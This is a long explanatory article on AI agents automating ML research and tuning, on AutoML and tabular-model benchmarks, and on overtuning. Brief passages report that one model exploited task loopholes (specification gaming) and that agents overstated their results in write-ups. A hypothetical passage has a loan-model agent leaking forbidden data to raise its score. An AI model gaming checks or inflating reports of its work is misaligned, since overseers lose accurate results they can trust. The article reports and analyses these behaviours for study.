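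More GPUs make combinations easier to test. SkyPilot, a project that makes software for running jobs on cloud machines, gave an agent 16 GPUs for eight hours. The agent ran about 910 experiments in waves of 10 to 13 and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974. In one wave it tested six widths at once, and width mattered more than any single hyperparameter. Some GPUs were faster than others, and without being told to, the agent began to screen ideas on the slower ones and confirm the best on the faster ones.

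### What Karpathy's agent found

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model. He recorded the result on nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which tracks how long eight GPUs need to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of 22 tests. The time fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Five identical runs averaged 0.2690 on those tests, above GPT-2's 0.2565.

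The changes carried over to a network twice as deep, which is good evidence that they were not just tricks for a five-minute run. It is less clear that finding them required an agent. Kahn quotes critics who said that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML. Karpathy answered that neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet.

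On the forum Hacker News, Karpathy also conceded that without more specific instructions the agent defaults to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning". Another participant argued that Bayesian optimization would have found most of the changes much faster, given a suitable list of settings. Karpathy gave as a counterexample a second round in which he told the agent to look for ideas in a related public project. The time then fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. The agent again did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote new parts for the network, some of which helped, including a gate and a skip connection.

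### Agents against ordinary tuning programs

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested the critics' claim on Karpathy's task. The team included Frank Hutter, who had worked on Auto-WEKA. They compared nine methods: four classical ones (TPE, SMAC, CMA-ES and random search), four that relied on a language model, and their own hybrid, Centaur.

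To build a fixed search space, the researchers wrote a program to collect every setting that Karpathy's script defines in capital letters. This produced 14 hyperparameters, including the number of layers, two batch sizes, four learning rates and the pattern of attention layers. They set the range for each by hand. One agent could edit the whole script, while the other methods could only choose values for the 14 settings.

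Every method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, in five-minute trials, and ran three times with different random seeds. The 24 hours did not include the time the language models took to write their suggestions. The main runs used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, and some extra runs used stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Karpathy's unmodified script scored about 0.991. In the table, the figure after ± is the standard deviation over the three runs.

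| Method | What it could change | Best score, average of three runs | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 | Whole script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
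| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent with Qwen | Whole script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original design | 14 settings | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version | 14 settings | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to the settings, with Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

(LLAMBO is a form of Bayesian optimization that uses a language model as the surrogate.)

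Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code-editing agents narrow the gap to the best classical methods but do not close it. With Opus 4.6, the gap to TPE is 0.0002, about a tenth of either method's standard deviation and too small to distinguish the two with three runs each. This result is better described as a tie, though TPE didn't need a language model. With Qwen, the agent was clearly behind. The classical methods reached a similar score about four times as fast.

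### Why memory failures mattered

Many configurations describe a network that does not fit in the GPU's memory, and those trials crash. Ferreira and colleagues found that avoiding such crashes mattered more than trying a wide variety of configurations. But the crashes took little time, since each lasted less than 30 seconds. Random search ran 568 trials on average, and the more than 300 that crashed used less than three of its 24 hours. It still completed about 250 trials, compared with about 280 for TPE.

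The crash rate is more useful as a sign of whether a method learns from its results. TPE and CMA-ES keep a running numerical summary of where good trials lie, and their later trials moved away from the regions that crashed. The original design of LLAMBO gave the language model a list of all earlier trials, including the failures, but the model didn't use it reliably, and its trials still crashed almost as often as those of random search.

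The agent limited to the 14 settings made only tiny changes to Karpathy's starting values, so it almost never crashed but hardly improved on them. The same Qwen model did much better when it could edit the script. But editing code takes a capable model. A version of Qwen with 0.8 billion parameters made almost no progress, and when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite edited the script, 87–94% of its trials failed, mostly because the new code did not run.

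The software around the model may cause some of an agent's forgetfulness. Mint Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a puzzle test whose official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted older actions too. When testers kept the reasoning and summarized old actions instead of deleting them, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Ferreira and colleagues turned off Qwen's extended reasoning and gave their agents no tools for looking things up, so a better setup might also have improved their results.

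### Centaur

Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial. In 30% of trials, the language model receives this proposal along with the center, size and shape of the distribution CMA-ES samples from, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. It may then replace the proposal with its own. CMA-ES updates its distribution based on the result either way.

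In one such trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and an attention pattern in which every layer covers the full text. The language model replaced these with a batch size of 64, which suits the hardware better, and short-range attention, which needs less memory. It also raised a learning rate. The trial achieved the best score of the run up to that point. CMA-ES has no information about what the settings mean, so it could have learned to make these changes only by trial and error.

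The language model replaced nearly every proposal it was given, but its suggestions were not better on average. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined in detail, it accounted for 32% of the trials and 25% of the improvements. They suggest that its main benefit was to help CMA-ES recover from unlucky starts. The standard deviation between runs fell from 0.0036 for CMA-ES alone to 0.0005 for Centaur with Qwen.

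The share of trials the language model chooses also matters. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.9902 when it chose 80% of the trials, far worse than CMA-ES alone. The 0.8-billion-parameter version scored 0.9744 when it chose only 10%, almost as good as Opus 4.6 at 30%. That score comes from two runs, and one of the three runs of plain CMA-ES reached 0.9741. Centaur's lead is promising but small, and it comes from a single task.

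### Giving the agent an optimizer

In Centaur, a fixed rule determines when the language model has a turn. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) reverses this arrangement by having an agent, Sara, run the search and use a Bayesian optimizer as a tool. Before each trial, Sara can get predictions or a suggested configuration from the surrogate, check how accurate the surrogate has been, narrow the ranges or change the acquisition function. It then chooses the configuration itself. Sara's instructions require it to state what it believes and what it expects to learn from the trial, which leaves a record that people can check.

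The researchers, most of them at Meta, used Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than Ferreira and colleagues had. They also tested Centaur with the same model, though not on Karpathy's task. The table shows the median gap, over ten runs, between the best trial and the best possible result. Ax is a standard package for Bayesian optimization, and the evenly spread trials are a slightly more systematic form of random search.

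| Task | Evenly spread trials | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical function with 20 settings, no description | 20.28 | 6.54 | 17.72 | 15.06 | 7.40 |
| Neural network for the Covertype dataset | 10.40 | 3.63 | 3.38 | 9.36 | 3.50 |
| Neural network for the Dionis dataset | 12.52 | 3.01 | 4.95 | 15.57 | 2.60 |
| Simulated chemical reaction (Buchwald–Hartwig) | 80.65 | 7.43 | 38.78 | 66.87 | 0.34 |

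For the last three tasks, the language models received a written description of the problem, which Ax cannot use. On the neural networks, the description mostly gave Sara and LLAMBO a faster start, and their final results were close to Ax's. It helped far more on the simulated reaction. Brunzema and colleagues wrote that simulation themselves, modeling it on a known reaction, so textbook knowledge may help more on it than on a real reaction. Without a description, Sara did about as well as Ax, while the other two language-model methods did badly.

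Centaur lost to Ax on all four tasks and to evenly spread trials on one. Brunzema and colleagues think its fixed schedule, which begins with CMA-ES alone, may make it slow to adapt. Each team's hybrid won on the tasks that team chose, so it's too early to say which way of combining a language model with a classical optimizer is better. Both teams did find that the combination searches a fixed list of settings better than a language model alone.

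The results for code editing are more likely to be out of date, because stronger models helped most there in the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and the newer Claude Fable 5 on a similar task, editing a neural network to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in as little training time as possible. Fable 5 set a new record, but it also exploited loopholes in the task. The test did not include TPE or any other classical method.

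### Do agents redesign models or adjust numbers?

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analyzed 10,469 experiments that two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days. The goal was to recognize collisions in dashcam videos. The agents chose a backbone (a network, trained in advance, that turns each video frame into numbers), a type of network to combine the frames, and the training settings. To compare the importance of design and tuning, Li calculated

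$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between architectures}}{\text{total variation in the scores}},$$

and got 0.94. Differences in architecture thus accounted for 94% of the variation and everything else for 6%. On a second dataset the share was 75%. Li concludes that the agents were discovering architectures and not just tuning.

The figure shows only that architecture mattered on this task. The choices included one backbone trained on video and several trained only on still images, which did far worse. A program that picked architectures at random would also have produced a high $\eta^2$. Architecture made little difference in the DARTS search space, where almost every design was good.

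The comparison with random search is more informative. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, against 0.965 for randomly drawn configurations, where 1 is perfect. Li elsewhere gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole project, so the size of this gap is doubtful. The agents apparently concentrated on good architectures sooner than random search did. But they chose from a written list of six backbones, five network types and four ways of pooling the results, and an ordinary sweep program generated most of the variants around their suggestions. Li also found that most of the early progress came from fixing four bugs in the surrounding software.

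METR (2026), which tests what AI systems can do, examined a case with no such list. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 36 contributors had set 77 records since 2024, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the recent records were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. METR graded every record by how original the idea was. The agents' contributions were all shallow to moderate, such as a faster way to compute the loss or a higher minimum learning rate, and all used or adapted existing ideas.

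Recent human contributions looked much the same, and four cases are too few to show a difference. Shallow ideas can also be useful. METR attributes about a 21-fold speedup to shallow and moderate ideas, out of 31-fold overall. It also warns that nobody outside the teams knows how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Research involves more than tuning to a score. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running, and sometimes invent a new method. Results from recent tests of these abilities seem to contradict each other.

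*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments. In each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Every model uses the same coding agent, so the models' own programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. A run ends after 40 hours of computation on an H100 GPU or 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert's result on each task as the standard.

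The result is a compute multiplier. A researcher who reaches the expert's score with half the computation has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 43% of the expert's computation. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1. A run also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

The rate of progress depends heavily on the measure. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. These rates are compatible because a slightly better score can be equivalent to a lot of extra computation, as it was in the 2020 tuning contest.

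*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, run at the research group Epoch AI. An agent is given a problem that people recently solved with a new training method, and the agent's underlying model has not been exposed to the solution. In the first test, the human method was to have a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the best result, 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, though the agents claimed more in their write-ups.

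In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that other scientists had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering. The scientists then judged the resulting papers as they would a colleague's work, and rejected both. Mint Research notes that the team had recorded its predictions before the runs, which makes the outcome harder to explain away.

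These findings fit together once the tasks are broken down:

| | Tuning to a score | Choosing experiments | Inventing a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | autoresearch | TasteVal | Epoch AI's evaluation |
| Who supplies the problem | A person | A person | A person |
| Feedback | A number every five minutes | Results of each experiment | Little until the idea nearly works |
| Help from published work | Often a great deal | General knowledge of the field | The key idea is deliberately missing |

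An agent that tunes to a score can recover from hundreds of mistakes, because each takes five minutes and shows up in the score. In TasteVal, mistakes set the agent back further, but each result still shows whether the last decision was sensible. An agent trying to invent a method may see no improvement from an idea that is nearly right, and so abandon it. More computation does not seem to solve this. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise found that agents carrying out whole research projects were held back by something other than computing power.

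Tests of judgment before any experiment point the same way. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and the researchers' agreement with each other was an estimated 77%. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models propose research from the literature up to 2025 and compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. (This measure gives no credit for a good idea that no scientist had that year.)

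All of these are snapshots of fast-changing systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

### Use inside companies

Companies already use agents for this work, although most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a model trained on internal data, and that performance improved by 19% after 37 experiments. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI gave its agent a fairly vague prompt, and the agent carried out the later stages of another model's training on its own.

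*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures from November 2026. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. OpenAI says people remain central to its AI development.

### From a list of values to a list of files

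With a fixed search space, a person decides before the first trial everything the program may do. In the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, the program could choose from 4 to 24 layers and six attention patterns. The log is a table with the same 14 columns for every trial. An analyst can use it to see that the search never tried a 30-layer network and to estimate how much each setting mattered.

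An agent that edits code is limited by a list of files it may change and by whatever its instructions forbid. Each trial is a different program, and the log is a series of edits with no common columns. An edit that adds a new kind of layer can't be placed on a numerical scale, so a surrogate can't easily predict the effect of a similar edit. Brunzema and colleagues give this as the reason Sara works only with defined settings. Kept edits also build on each other. To measure what the twelfth edit contributes to the final model, someone has to remove it and retrain, and the later edits may not work without it.

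The freedom has advantages. One of the agents in the contest that METR studied found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting called window_size, a bug that people had missed for months. A tuning program with window_size in its search space would have shown that the setting made no difference, but could not have read the code to find out why.

Karpathy let the agent change only one file, partly so that people could review its edits. His setup has 630 lines of code. He describes the code that trains the largest models as far bigger and more complex, so its reviewers would have much more to read.

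If the bank let an agent edit its loan script freely, the agent could make decisions that AutoML usually leaves to people. The script might contain the code that fills in missing values, the list of permitted columns and the split between training and validation loans. The agent could start treating blank mortgage entries as −1, restore the borrower's address or move loans between the two sets, and it would keep any change that improved the score. To prevent such changes, the bank would have to put the definition of default, the permitted columns, the split and the scoring code in files that the agent cannot edit.

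## How well do automatically built models perform?

Researchers have compared automatically built models with those from other automated systems, with ordinary models that were untuned or simply tuned, and with models built by human experts. A good result in one comparison is weak evidence of a good result in the others. For example, an AutoML program could beat eight others but improve only slightly on boosted trees with default settings, and lose to an analyst who knows which columns of a loan table matter. Researchers have often compared automated systems with each other, but rarely with experts.

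### AutoML systems against each other

*AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open-source AutoML systems on 71 classification and 33 regression tasks. Each system had the same kind of rented machine, with eight virtual processors and 32 GB of memory, and one or four hours per task. Each system's developers chose the mode it ran in, so that poor results could not be blamed on bad settings.

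AutoGluon's most accurate preset had the best average rank in almost every setting, and TPOT, which evolves pipelines by making small changes to good ones, had the worst. AutoGluon achieved this by stacking preset models, without any search. Its lead over the runner-up was usually not statistically significant, and most of the other systems were close together. The best systems performed almost equally well on tables with up to 8,237 rows and a moderate number of columns, but AutoGluon had a large lead on bigger tables.

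Running the systems for four hours gave only slightly better results than running them for one. Gijsbers and colleagues suspect that the search space limited many systems. If the best result on a task requires a stacked ensemble, a program that can't build one won't reach it however long it runs. AutoGluon has presets whose finished models predict faster but less accurately, which could suit a lender that has to answer applicants within a second.

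Some runs crashed, and the ranking depends on how a benchmark counts them. An earlier study left out the datasets on which a system had failed, which can reward a system for crashing on hard datasets. Gijsbers and colleagues instead gave every failed run the score of a model that ignores its input. On the Home Credit table, such a model would give every applicant an 8.1% chance of default. This penalty is harsh, but it reflects that a bank has no model to use if its AutoML program crashes.

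Gijsbers and colleagues left Auto-sklearn 2.0 out of the main ranking because of how it uses meta-learning. Its developers had built its portfolio from public datasets, which probably included many of the datasets in the benchmark.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the systems date from 2021 and 2023. AutoGluon has changed a great deal since then. According to the developers' notes for *Version 1.4.0*, a new preset that includes tabular foundation models does better in five minutes than the older "best" preset does in four hours. The new preset needs a GPU, and in that version it used the foundation models only for tables of up to 30,000 rows.

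### How TabArena rates models

TabArena is a public leaderboard for models that make predictions from tabular data, and its maintainers keep adding new models. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They rejected the rest for reasons such as duplication, unclear licenses, data that were not really tabular, and tasks with no practical use.

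They tested most types of model in three forms. The default form uses preset hyperparameters. The tuned form uses whichever of about 200 configurations, nearly all random, scored best in eight-fold cross-validation. The tuned and ensembled form takes a weighted average of the predictions from several of those configurations. The first round of experiments trained about 25 million models and took the equivalent of 15 years on one machine.

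The leaderboard ranks models by Elo rating, a system that chess players use. Each pair of models "plays" on the same split of a dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A 100-point lead in rating corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead to winning 91% of the time. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition. Ratings shift a little whenever someone adds a model, so they are comparable only within one version of the leaderboard.

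Elo counts wins and ignores their size. A model that is always better by a hair gets a very high rating. TabArena therefore also reports a measure called improvability, which this section calls the error gap. If a model has error $e$ on a dataset and the best method has error $e_{\text{best}}$, the gap is

$$\frac{e - e_{\text{best}}}{e},$$

averaged over the datasets. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the error is 1 minus the AUC. A loan model with an AUC of 0.75 has a gap of 4% if the best method reaches 0.76.

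The error gap can mislead too. If one model has an AUC of 0.997 and another 0.998, the gap is 33%, though both are nearly perfect. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that two datasets of this kind, one about company bankruptcies, account for most of the remaining gap between its model and a rival from TabArena's top ten.

### The standings in October 2026

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published the full leaderboard of 99 entries at the end of October 2026. The top ten were all tabular foundation models with default settings. The table shows some of the entries:

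| Entry | Kind of model | Elo | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular-L | Tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | Tabular foundation model | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Tabular foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| TabPFN-3 | Tabular foundation model | 1,626 | 11.7% |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | Neural network | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
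| XGBoost, default | Boosted trees | 1,209 | 20.8% |
| Random forest, default | Decision trees | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model, default | Linear or logistic regression | 861 | 38.2% |

The top two entries are effectively tied. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports that its first-place model beats LimiX-2 in only 49% of direct comparisons and that the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. LimiX-2 has the smaller error gap, but Kumo Tabular-L predicts about 36 times as fast, which may matter more to a user than a difference of nine Elo points.

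These models lead boosted trees by much more than the uncertainty in the ratings. By the Elo formula, Kumo Tabular-L should beat tuned and ensembled LightGBM about 96% of the time. TabPFN-3.5 also beats full AutoML systems. Prior Labs rates it at 1,866 and the best version of AutoGluon 1.6 at 1,786. That version of AutoGluon trains for up to four hours and can include foundation models.

Rankings change quickly. When Prior Labs released TabPFN-3 in May 2026, it was the strongest single model on TabArena. It won at least 80% of comparisons with tuned and ensembled versions of each of the three main boosted-tree programs, and 56% of comparisons with AutoGluon 1.5. Less than six months later, it ranked twelfth.

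### The people who run the leaderboard

Several of TabArena's creators also build models that compete on it. Erickson and colleagues disclosed in 2025 that some of them had helped develop AutoGluon, RealMLP, TabICL and the second version of TabPFN. The overlap has since grown. Prior Labs lists five of TabArena's seven authors as contributors to TabPFN-3.5, and a sixth, David Holzmüller, is an author of Kumo Tabular.

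This doesn't mean the results are wrong, and rivals can check them because the datasets, code and stored predictions are public. Much of the same group also wrote the paper that best documents where tabular foundation models fall short. The more serious risk is that the test answers are public too. Qu and colleagues measured the effect of their design changes on 36 of TabArena's datasets. Any team that uses such measurements to choose a design is partly tuning to the leaderboard, so its score will be somewhat better than its results on new tables. Gijsbers and colleagues raised the same concern about their own benchmark and saw no practical way to avoid it except collecting new datasets.

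### Where tabular foundation models do less well

TabArena includes only datasets that can be tested fairly by splitting their rows at random into training and test sets. Researchers call such data IID, for "independent and identically distributed". A lender's data are different, because the lender trains a model on past loans to predict future ones, and may also use it in a country that the training data don't cover.

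Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, built a second benchmark, BeyondArena, to include these cases. Of its 142 datasets, 21 have temporal splits, where the test rows are later than the training rows, and 18 have grouped splits, where the test rows come from a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Some tables have a million rows. Across 11 models, the open-source foundation models matched or beat the other models on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Boosted trees and conventional neural networks still did better on grouped data and on larger tables.

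TabPFN-3's advantage is smaller on BeyondArena, the broader benchmark. On TabArena's classification tasks, it leads tuned and ensembled CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, by 230 points, which corresponds to winning 79% of the time. In Cheng and colleagues' BeyondArena results, the lead on classification is 64 points, which corresponds to winning 59% of the time.

Prior Labs had reported better results for TabPFN-3 on large tables. On 13 datasets with 100,000 to a million rows and at most 200 columns, it beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours. But the company chose those datasets itself, and they suit the model's design, which condenses each row early. In its later report on the stronger TabPFN-3.5, the company concedes that tuned neural networks still lead on BeyondArena's large, grouped and temporal datasets. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches them on grouped and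 temporal data. Kumo Tabular-L has since taken first place on BeyondArena overall, but Qu and colleagues say that it too ranks lowest on grouped splits and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows.

*TabBench V2*, a benchmark from the company NeuralkAI with 189 classification tasks, gives a more detailed picture for models of the TabPFN-3 generation. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* puts their overall win rate at about 83% and lists rules of thumb for choosing a model:

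| Kind of table | Type of model that tended to win |
|---|---|
| Under 44,000 rows, under 15% categorical columns | Tabular foundation model |
| Fairly small, many categorical columns | Boosted trees |
| Over 44,000 rows, two classes | Boosted trees |
| Large, with many classes or very unequal ones | Tuned neural network |

These rules are rough. The Home Credit table is large, has two classes and is very unbalanced, so it fits both of the last two rows. The rules also conflict with TabArena, where TabPFN-3 leads the boosted trees even on the 15 datasets with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows. The two benchmarks use different datasets, and the 83% is based on accuracy while TabArena uses AUC for two-class problems. A bank can't tell from either benchmark which model would do better on its own table.

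Results from medicine are less favorable to these models. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) compared TabPFN with twelve older methods on twelve yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting survival or the spread of a cancer. The number of patients ranged from 788 to 139,528. TabPFN beat the best older method on only two tasks, and most differences in AUC were within 0.02. Its median running time was 5.5 times as long.

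TabPFN's two wins out of twelve are a better result than they seem, because to win a task it had to beat the best of twelve rivals. If all 13 methods were equally good, each would come first on about one task in 13. The result therefore doesn't show that any single older method is as good as TabPFN overall, but it does show that a hospital that already compares several methods would gain little by adding TabPFN.

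### What tuning adds to good defaults

The 2020 contest compared tuning programs with random search, not with untuned models. TabArena tests the same types of model with and without tuning. The figures below come from Prior Labs. The last column is the chance, according to the Elo formula, that the tuned version beats the default one.

| Model | Error gap, default | Error gap, tuned | Error gap, tuned and ensembled | Training time per 1,000 rows, default and tuned | Tuned beats default |
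|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 20.6% | 17.1% | 16.4% | 2 s and 417 s | 74% |
| XGBoost | 20.1% | 17.4% | 17.1% | 2 s and 693 s | 67% |
| CatBoost | 16.9% | 16.3% | 16.1% | 6 s and 1,346 s | 54% |
| RealMLP | 19.8% | 15.6% | 14.3% | 10 s and 2,951 s | 74% |

These gaps give a rough estimate of how much tuning reduces error. With a gap of 20.6%, LightGBM's error is 1/(1 − 0.206), or 1.26 times that of the best method. Tuning lowers the gap to 17.1% and the ratio to 1.21, which removes about 4% of LightGBM's error. Tuning removes about 5% of the error for RealMLP and less than 1% for CatBoost. For a loan model with an AUC of 0.75, a 4% reduction in error would raise the AUC to 0.76.

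The improvement may be worth 200 times as much training for a lender with a large portfolio, where slightly better ranking can save a lot of money. But choosing a good model type can help as much as tuning a weaker one. CatBoost with default settings has about the same rating as XGBoost after tuning and ensembling (1,355 and 1,352). Switching from tuned LightGBM to TabPFN-3.5 removes roughly another 11% of the error. TabPFN-3.5 trains in about two seconds per 1,000 rows, but it needs a GPU.

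TabArena may slightly understate how much tuning can help, because it uses random search. Koster and Sigrist got slightly better results on boosted trees with SMAC. They also found a larger loss from default settings than one might infer from TabArena's figures, but the two papers use different error measures and different default settings.

In AMLB, Gijsbers and colleagues compared AutoML systems with a random forest that had some simple tuning, a more demanding baseline than an untuned model. Every system except TPOT had a better average rank than this random forest, but only AutoGluon and LightAutoML were significantly better than the baselines in every setting. Users of the other systems might have done nearly as well with a few lines of ordinary code.

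### Comparisons with human experts

Data science contests offer a way to compare software with people. On Kaggle, a website that hosts them, thousands of people build models for the same table of data, and a leaderboard ranks the models. Gijsbers and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Zöller and Huber, who entered AutoML systems in such contests that had already ended. The best human competitors found better solutions than the software did. The systems' ranking in the contests was also very different from their ranking on ordinary benchmarks.

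Gijsbers and colleagues warn that leaderboard results like these are hard to interpret. Entries range from serious attempts to random test runs, and many do no better than a simple baseline, so a program that beats most of the leaderboard has beaten many people who made little effort. Most of the human results are also several years old, from people who had weaker hardware and algorithms than they would have today. Leaderboards also don't record how many hours each person worked.

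The two 2012 studies that compared random search and Bayesian optimization with expert tuning tested only the choice of hyperparameters. People had already designed the networks and prepared the data, so the results don't show whether software could have built the models on its own.

Another comparison used SAP SALT, a set of linked business tables. *Relational Foundation Models vs Tabular Foundation Models*, a marketing page from Kumo, which makes the winning model, reports 89% accuracy for a pretrained model that needed no feature engineering or training, and 75% for PhD data scientists using XGBoost. The data scientists first had to combine the tables into one, and their score would depend heavily on how much time they had for this and how well they knew the business. Without that information, the gap could reflect a better model or a rushed human effort.

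All of these comparisons and benchmarks leave little room for the work in which knowledge of the data matters most. In TabArena, someone has already chosen the goal, the rows and the columns. Erickson and colleagues did no feature engineering beyond what the datasets contained, and note that doing more could improve accuracy and change the ranking. A credit analyst might also notice a column that leaks the outcome. Removing it would lower the validation score, so a program that only maximizes that score would keep it.

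TasteVal, which compared models with 24 recruited experts, comes closer to a fair design because it counts the computation each side uses, but it tests judgment about AI research rather than work with a company's own tables. For tables, a convincing test would give experienced analysts and a current AutoML system the same raw data, description of the business and limit on computation, record the hours people spent on each side, and score both on later cases. A bank could run a small version by having its analysts and the software each build a model from loans up to 2024, then comparing the predictions with the outcomes of its 2025 loans.

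## What can go wrong while the score improves?

An automated search keeps the model with the best score, but a score can improve while the model gets no better, or even gets worse. The simplest cause is luck. A validation set has a limited number of cases, so a model can score well by chance, and the more configurations a search tries, the more likely it is that one of them will.

### How luck picks a winner

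Suppose 100 configurations of the loan model are equally good, each with a true error of 20%. The program tests each configuration on its own random sample of 200 loans. On average a configuration gets 40 of them wrong, but the number varies by chance. The standard deviation of the measured error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} \approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8 percentage points. The lowest of 100 independent measurements typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the average. The winner will therefore appear to have an error of about 13%, although its error on new loans will be 20%.

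With 5,000 loans per test, the winner would appear to have an error of 18.6%. Real searches usually test every configuration on the same loans, which also weakens the effect because the measured errors are then correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the winner of the 200-loan search would appear to have an error of 15% instead of 13%.

In this example luck distorts only the estimate, because all the configurations are equally good. When they differ, luck can also cause the search to choose a worse one. Suppose the fifth trial's configuration has a true error of 18% and gets exactly 36 of the 200 loans wrong. A later configuration with a true error of 20% has about a 21% chance of getting fewer than 36 wrong. After ten such trials, there is a 90% chance that at least one has replaced the better configuration.

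### Overtuning

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this kind of loss overtuning. Their definition considers only configurations that held the lead at some point in the search. If $\lambda_t^*$ is the leader after $t$ trials and $\text{test}(\lambda)$ is a configuration's true error, then

$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*).$$

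To compare different searches, they divide this by the most that any leader had improved on the first configuration. An invented search with three leaders shows how the measure works:

| Trial that took the lead | Validation error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 25% |
| 5 | 18% | 18% |
| 12 | 16% | 20% |

The overtuning is 2 points. The best leader had improved on the first by 7 points, so the relative overtuning is 2/7, meaning the search lost 29% of its progress. If the last configuration had a true error of 26%, the relative overtuning would be 8/7, and the bank would have done better to keep its first configuration.

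A validation error that is lower than the true error is not overtuning by itself. If every configuration looks five points better than it is, the search still picks the best one.

Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed the records of seven large collections of tuning runs, all based on random search or fixed grids. They found no overtuning in about 60% of the runs. In about 10%, the search lost all its progress or ended up worse than it started. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while two showed it in more than half of their runs.

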